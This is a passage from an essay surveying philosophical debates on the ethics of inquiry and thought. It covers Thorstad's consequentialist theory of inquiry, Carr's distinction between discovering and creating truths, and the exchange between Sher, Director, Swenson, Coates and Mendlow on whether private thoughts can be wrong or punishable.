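Suppose a woman wants to know how many windows an office block has, so she stands across the street and counts them. Meanwhile she could learn many other things. A bus goes by with an advertisement on its side, and the clock over the bank is slow. If she pays attention to any of this, she will lose count, so she has to ignore it to count well. But she can see the clock, and it would be reasonable for her to believe that it is slow.

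In 2020 the philosopher Jane Friedman argued that plausible norms of inquiry conflict with the traditional norms of belief, and suggested that the traditional norms may be false. Thorstad discusses her argument in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* ("zetetic" means "to do with inquiry"). Under *evidentialism*, one of the traditional norms, a belief is rational if and only if the person's total evidence supports it and she bases it on that evidence.

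The count doesn't refute evidentialism in this form, because someone who never notices the clock has no belief about it to criticise. The two would conflict only if a norm required her to believe whatever she has good evidence for, or at least always permitted her to. The requirement is implausible, since it would fill her mind with trivial beliefs about buses. The permission is more reasonable, but it may not conflict with the count, just as a library's rules can allow her to borrow a book without conflicting with her promise to her sister not to read it.

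Thorstad gives two cases that fit evidentialism better. Gertrude, who runs security for a large shop, has seventeen hours of video of one customer's visits. After an hour she has extremely convincing evidence that the customer is stealing, but she watches the other sixteen hours before making up her mind. Loeb is mildly curious whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts he thinks of all favour Mainz, so he concludes that it has more people, although everything he knows, taken together, favours Lübeck.

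Gertrude wasted two working days but reached a well-supported belief. Loeb spent a sensible amount of effort on a trivial question and formed a belief that goes against his evidence. If a belief and the inquiry behind it had to be rational or irrational together, we would have to give up one verdict in each case. Thorstad keeps all four verdicts by judging the inquiry and the belief separately, as he did with the hotel booking.

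### What makes an inquiry right

Thorstad's *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) develops this into a theory for people with limited time, memory and attention. In his summary for The Brains Blog, *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, he applies the act consequentialist's test to inquiry because it is an activity, and he sees no reason to treat it differently from other activities just because much of it happens in the head. He judges inquiry by its expected value, calculated from the person's total evidence. He counts knowledge and understanding as good in themselves, along with things like health and wealth.

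A right inquiry is also rational only if the person undertakes it for the reasons that make it right. Suppose a driver has her brakes inspected before a trip through the mountains, and this is the best thing she could do. Her inquiry is both right and rational if she does it because the pedal has felt soft, but it is not rational if she does it because of her horoscope.

In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, Thorstad outlines three arguments for the theory. The first is that a theory for limited thinkers has to explain how to weigh one use of their time against another, why important questions deserve more thought, and why stereotyping is so often irrational when other quick guesses are fine. He would defend someone who assumes that a tree in his home town is a pine, but not someone who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. Suppose both guesses are right nine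 times in ten, a mistake about the tree loses 0.5 points, a mistake about the woman loses 50, and looking more closely loses 1. Guessing then loses an average of 0.05 points for the tree and 5 for the woman, so a closer look that prevents the mistake is worthwhile only for the woman.

> Guess that the tree is a pine: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
>
> Guess that the woman is a secretary: 0.1 × 50 = 5
>
> Look more closely: 1

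He should guess about the tree but look more closely at the name card in front of the woman. By this calculation, he is at fault for not looking, rather than for his estimate of the odds. This suits Thorstad, who doesn't want harm to affect which beliefs the evidence supports.

Thorstad's second argument is that the theory explains norms that philosophers already accept. Gilbert Harman argued that people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivial beliefs, because forming them wastes effort, storing them takes up memory, and having too many makes the useful ones harder to find. A consequentialist can count all three as bad consequences. Many people also think that we owe our friends some partiality in how we think about them. Thorstad applies this to inquiry, so a woman who hears an ugly rumour about a friend might owe it to him to look harder for an innocent explanation, but not to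 believe he is innocent whatever she finds. Finally, people should draw some of the logical consequences of what they know, but nobody can draw them all. In chess, the rules and the position determine the best move, but no player can calculate that far. How far a player should calculate depends on what a better move is worth to her, as with the value of computation.

His third argument is that the theory shows some apparent mistakes to be reasonable. Asked when George Washington was born, someone might start from 1776, the date of the Declaration of Independence, and work backwards because he remembers that Washington was a grown man by then. If he stops at 1740, he is eight years too late, and people who use this method tend to stop too close to where they started. But each further adjustment takes effort and may not be worth making.

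In the *Wason selection task*, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, and most choose badly by the standards of logic. Their choices look better if we assume they are looking for informative evidence about which things tend to occur together. To test whether everyone who eats a certain mushroom gets a rash, it is logical to question people without a rash, since one of them may have eaten it. But few people have a rash or eat the mushroom, so questioning someone with a rash is usually more informative.

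These explanations are attractive, but some are easy to produce because the theory has a long list of goods. If the calculation about friendship gave the wrong result, Thorstad could assign friendship more value. His explanations of clutter and of Washington's birthday are more impressive because they depend on drawbacks that we would have to count anyway.

### Good inquiry into a bad question

In the online symposium that opens with Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Alexandra Peláez objects that Thorstad makes inquiry a matter of practical decision and leaves nothing distinctive about it. She imagines someone who investigates a conspiracy theory. Even if he should have spent his weekend on something else, he can investigate well or badly, depending on whether he uses reliable sources and takes contrary evidence seriously. These standards seem to come from inquiry itself.

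Thorstad replies that most of this is compatible with his view. Inquiry may have an aim of its own, and one inquiry may be better than another *as an inquiry*, but that doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. Similarly, a burglar can pick a lock well without there being a special burglar's sense in which he ought to pick it. Thorstad also rejects the label "practical", because his theory counts knowledge and understanding as well as time and money. He denies that inquiry has a separate, purely epistemic kind of "ought". People often inquire for ordinary reasons, as when they check the weather before a picnic, and they criticise inquiries in ordinary terms, such as "that's a waste of time".

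Peláez is right that we need a way to say that a pointless investigation was careful. Thorstad can say this, but he has to treat it as praise for the investigator's skill. If the investigator won't stop and asks how carefully to check her sources, he can also compare the options she has left, but that comparison gives the aim of inquiry no distinctive role.

Z Quanbeck raises a different problem in Syndicate. If an inquiry is right only when nothing else would do more good, reading celebrity gossip is irrational for almost everyone, since the reader could be finding out how to help people instead. The man who worked back from 1776 to guess Washington's birthday may have used a sensible method, but he could probably have done more good by doing something else. Quanbeck concludes that Thorstad hasn't shown such people to be rational by Thorstad's own standard. He would add more lenient kinds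 of rationality, so that someone could be epistemically rational if her inquiry brings her accurate beliefs, or prudentially rational if it is good for her.

Thorstad answers that extra kinds of rationality would bring extra demands. The philosopher Derek Parfit ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth. A purely epistemic kind of rationality might require the same of Thorstad, who would rather eat a hot dinner and brush his teeth without reading. This is a good reply to the complaint that his theory asks too much, but it gives less support to his claim to have vindicated the man who guessed 1740. To defend that claim, he could use his suggestion elsewhere in the reply that acts may be more or less right, since guessing from 1776 is at least better than spending an hour on the question.

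Another contributor, Jeremy Shipley, mostly agrees with Thorstad and tries to explain why we should judge inquiry by its consequences but not belief. He argues that blame has to fit its object, so we shouldn't blame an innocent man to calm a mob, even if it would work. Belief has to fit the evidence in the same way. Shipley writes that calling a belief justified because it does good is like praising a gutter ball because the other team's more numerous fans enjoyed it. But he thinks practical reasons can affect how much evidence is *enough*. Clifford's shipowner might then need more evidence that his ship is sound when it is carrying emigrants than when it is empty in the harbour, though his hopes for the insurance would still not be evidence either way. Thorstad accepts that his own theory is consistent with this view but doesn't endorse it.

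### Burning the evidence

Thorstad lets accuracy compete with other goods. In *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, Carr argues against a simpler theory that judges inquiry by accuracy alone. In Carr's example, a biologist finds a small, isolated ecosystem whose plants and animals will change unpredictably. She can watch it and remain unsure about most of its future, or she can burn it and know that it will contain only ash from then on. Burning it would make her beliefs about it far more accurate, but no norm of inquiry requires her to do so.

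One might object that a heap of ash is complicated too, so she would be ignorant of much about it. Carr suggests that she turn the ecosystem into diamond instead and bury it in concrete. One might also object that she could learn general laws of biology by watching the ecosystem, which would improve her beliefs about much else. Carr then supposes that she could learn the same laws from many similar ecosystems.

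Carr's explanation is that people can come to have true beliefs by *discovering* truths or by *creating* them, and that inquiry aims only at discovery. The same distinction applies to Emily's bribe, which had her give up one true belief to get ten others. In another of Carr's cases, someone who wants to know where a flock of migrating birds will be next January traps them in his basement. He can now answer very confidently, but he has given up on finding out where they would have gone.

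Experiments also change the world, so Carr has to explain why they are allowed. Suppose a woman wonders what her cat would do if she put a finger in its mouth while it yawned. When she tries it, she changes whether her finger is in the cat's mouth, but not what the cat would do if it were there. Carr leaves the puzzle open but tentatively suggests that accuracy matters in inquiry only when it is about things the inquirer can't affect, including what would follow from each of her options. The biologist who burns the ecosystem loses her chance to learn what would have happened if she had watched.

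Thorstad can agree that the biologist shouldn't light the match, because she would destroy something valuable and knowing that ash is ash isn't worth much. Carr goes further and thinks that trapping the birds is bad *as inquiry*, even apart from its effect on the birds. She also argues that some experiments, such as giving electric shocks to octopuses, may be good inquiry and morally wrong. Thorstad could describe the same conflict by saying that the pain outweighs the gain in knowledge.

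She has a better argument about what inquiry is. Eating tacos gives her evidence that the salsa hasn't gone off, so if gathering evidence is inquiry, everything is. She thinks a theory of inquiry therefore needs norms specific to inquiry, or it has no subject matter. This is awkward for Thorstad's book about inquiry, but it doesn't refute his theory. He applies the same test to eating as to investigating, so he loses little if the border between them is vague.

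### A mind without laws

On Thorstad's principles, a man who spends an evening imagining how to ruin a rival can be criticized because he could have spent the time better, even though he gathers no evidence. Sher disagrees if the criticism is moral. In *A Wild West of the Mind*, the title of both a 2019 article and a 2021 book, he argues that in the purely mental realm "no thoughts or attitudes are either forbidden or required".

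According to Director's *The Sheriff in Our Minds* (2022), Sher allows that a cruel fantasy may reveal a bad character, that a belief may be unjustified, and that thoughts can make an action worse. For example, Smith does something worse if he pushes Jones to hurt him than if he pushes him out of the way of a train. Sher exempts only thoughts that stay in the mind, including intentions that the person hasn't begun to carry out.

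Sher gives two reasons for treating thoughts differently from actions. First, rules about actions have clear boundaries. A rule against shooting someone covers what happens between the decision to pull the trigger and the bullet's arrival. But a rule against *thinking* of shooting him would spread, in Sher's image, like dye in water. To obey it, I might have to stop dwelling on how he wronged me, recalling certain films, and thinking about our next meeting while at a shooting range. Second, thoughts don't reach the people they are about. The rival in the man's fantasy is a "shadow" person, to whom nobody has obligations.

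Sher also argues for freedom of mind, in a passage that Swenson (2023) quotes at some length in *Risky Thoughts*. He says that someone who thinks morality governs her thoughts must constantly censor them, so her mind can never wander freely. He compares private thought to a conversation. We stick to safe subjects with strangers and rarely learn much, and a person who is equally guarded with herself will also learn little.

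A consequentialist should take this last argument seriously, because the censor is one of the rule's effects. But if a mind without a censor is valuable because of what it discovers and enjoys, the consequentialist must weigh that value against whatever harm its thoughts lead to.

### The empty mountain

Director replies that actions, too, can lead to others we can't control. If Smith knows that driving down Jones's street will fill him with uncontrollable rage, he shouldn't do it, even though driving down a street is usually harmless. Yet we don't conclude that murder is exempt from moral rules. Sher could answer that people have much less control over which thought follows another than over whether they act on an impulse. Director accepts that this may be generally true, but thinks it shows only that rules about thought apply less often. Still, Smith can decide to avoid a street, but he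 may not notice where a train of thought is leading until it gets there.

Director also asks what is so special about the mind. Suppose a man who hates some ethnic group silently thinks that a massacre of its members was justified, and another man says the same thing aloud, alone on a mountain. Nobody will hear either of them, and neither will become more likely to hurt anyone. If the silent thought is permissible because it reaches nobody, the speech must be too. Director thinks the speech is wrong because it is wrong to endorse evil ideas, so he thinks the silent endorsement is wrong too. He doesn't think it is wrong merely to have the idea in mind, because then nobody could write a book condemning it without doing wrong.

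Consequentialists can't easily accept that explanation, since by stipulation neither man's endorsement has bad effects. They would have to count the hatred as bad in itself, or agree with Sher that it shows only what sort of man he is.

Director's other argument does concern harm. Chris's friends think well of him. Alastair wants his friends to think well of him too, but they constantly enjoy imagining how they might kill him. They would never do it, and he never finds out. Director says that Alastair's life is going worse than Chris's, and compares him to a husband whose wife is secretly unfaithful. If people can suffer harms they never feel, a thought can harm someone who never learns of it.

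Alastair's unfulfilled wish cannot by itself explain what is wrong with his friends' fantasies. A job candidate also wants her interviewers to think well of her, but an honest interviewer may decide, on good evidence, that she would be hopeless. His opinion frustrates her wish just as surely, yet he has done nothing wrong. What is wrong with the fantasies must therefore also depend on the kind of thoughts they are, or on what friends owe each other.

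### A professor and his students

Swenson defends the more modest view that some thoughts are wrong because they are too risky. He applies it only to mental acts a person could have avoided, so an image that pops into someone's head doesn't count. In his main example, a professor believes for years, without good evidence, that his students are spoilt and don't deserve his attention, and often dwells on this before class.

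Suppose 100 students a year come to him for help, and he brushes off 5 of them in a year without the brooding and 15 in a year with it. The brooding raises each student's chance of going without help from 5 to 15 per cent. But the brooding does not itself turn anyone away, and a student whom he helps despite it may be no worse off. If we criticise the brooding for its effects, we have to criticise it for the risk it creates, as we would criticise driving too fast on a road that turned out to be empty.

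Sher replies that in such cases the professor always has the final say about how he treats his students. Swenson doesn't think this helps much. He imagines Peter, who can hide a gun in a restaurant either for himself or for a murderous robot. If he hides it for the robot, there is a 1 per cent chance that it will kill someone, and if he hides it for himself, there is a 99 per cent chance that he will. Peter would be in control of his own crime, but he should obviously hide the gun for the robot. A person's control over what he does later matters because it may make the harm less likely, so it doesn't excuse him when it has no such effect.

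Swenson takes Sher's worry about the censor more seriously. He agrees that constant vigilance would be a heavy burden, and argues that this burden counts against a duty to be vigilant. Suppose each student whom the professor brushes off because of his brooding loses 20 points. If he turned his mind to something else whenever he noticed himself brooding, he would lose 10 points to the effort over the year, and 2 extra students would go without help. If he watched his thoughts all the time, no extra students would go without help, but he would lose 300 points to the strain.

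> Let the thoughts run: 10 × 20 = 200
>
> Turn away on noticing them: 2 × 20 + 10 = 50
>
> Watch for them constantly: 300

Swenson proposes rules such as not deliberately starting on a thought you know is too risky, turning away when you find yourself having one, and asking every few weeks whether your thoughts have fallen into a bad pattern. None of these rules requires you to monitor your thoughts constantly.

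He adds that forbidding irrational beliefs asks less of us than forbidding rational ones, since we already have to follow the evidence. The professor loses no knowledge by giving up a belief he had no grounds for. If his students really were lazy, he could go on believing it, but he would need another way to make himself help them.

Swenson's view may also be easier to accept than Director's, because it doesn't depend on harms that nobody feels. But it gives little reason to object to a fantasy that has no further effects. Swenson suspects that some thoughts are wrong even then, but doesn't defend this claim. Sher can also point out that most people keep their contempt to themselves, so their thoughts carry little risk. This is probably true of a single nasty thought, but less true of one repeated daily for years.

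In *A Defense of Weak Moralism*, Coates (2023) argues against Sher without relying on risk. He denies that the value of moral freedom clearly outweighs other values, and he argues that valuing anything places rational constraints on one's private mental states. For example, a woman who values a friendship can hardly enjoy the thought of her friend's ruin and still value the friendship in the same way. Coates concludes that because we have reason to value what is morally valuable, we have reason to keep our minds within those constraints. Sher could perhaps accept that we have such reasons but deny that they amount to duties, just as a person may have good reason to take up the piano without being obliged to.

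### Wrong, dangerous and unpunished

Sher's thesis may appeal to people partly because they fear being punished for their thoughts. But someone can reject the thesis and still oppose such punishment. Mendlow (2018), in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, argues that the state must not punish thoughts, even though some are dangerous, wrong and provable.

Mendlow's main example is a settled intention to kill. Someone who wants to kill an enemy may do nothing about it, but someone who intends to has committed himself to watching for an opportunity and taking it. He can change his mind, but people tend to stick to their decisions. If he is competent and has the means, his intention may create as great a risk of death as reckless driving, which the law punishes. Mendlow also thinks the intention wrongs its target even if the would-be killer is too incompetent to be dangerous.

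Courts can sometimes prove what a person intends, too. In 1999 the US Supreme Court held that the federal law against carjacking with intent to cause death or serious injury covers a thief who is willing to kill the driver only if he has to. Mendlow notes that the evidence of the thief's intention seems to have come entirely from an accomplice who described the plan. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen feared that if every improper thought were a crime, all mankind would be criminals. Mendlow answers that life would be equally intolerable if every unkind *act* were a crime, but nobody takes this as a reason to legalise murder.

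He also grants that policing thought would invite abuse and forced confessions. Those are good reasons for a state not to try it, but they don't explain why a man whom it punished for a thought he really had could complain that it had wronged *him*. Mendlow's own explanation is:

1. The state may punish a type of wrong only if it may, in principle, use force to stop people from committing it, simply because it is wrong.
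2. The state may not force its way into someone's mind to stop a thought simply because the thought is wrong.
3. So the state may not punish thoughts.

The police may take stolen goods from a thief by force, so the state may punish theft. The police may also try to talk a man out of his plan to kill, follow him, and stand ready to stop him. But using a gas to make him forget the plan would violate what Mendlow calls his right to *mental integrity*, even if the gas did him no other harm. Punishing him for the plan would be an indirect way of controlling his mind.

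Neither premise is beyond doubt. Mendlow defends the first mainly as a feature of the existing legal system, and admits that he hasn't fully justified it. Defending the second requires explaining why the right to control one's own mind is so much stronger than the right to control one's own hands, which the police may seize. He suspects that a person's thoughts, more than her actions, make her who she is. Even so, American law sometimes lets the state forcibly medicate a dangerous prisoner or a psychotic defendant who is unfit for trial. If safety can justify this, one might ask why preventing a grave wrong can't. Mendlow puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to intrude, and concedes that we know too little about these rights to say that nobody could ever meet it.

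Mendlow's argument forbids the state to *punish* a man for intending to kill, but he sees no barrier in principle to detaining the man for other people's safety. The state would have to show that nothing less would protect them, and Mendlow doubts that it ever could.
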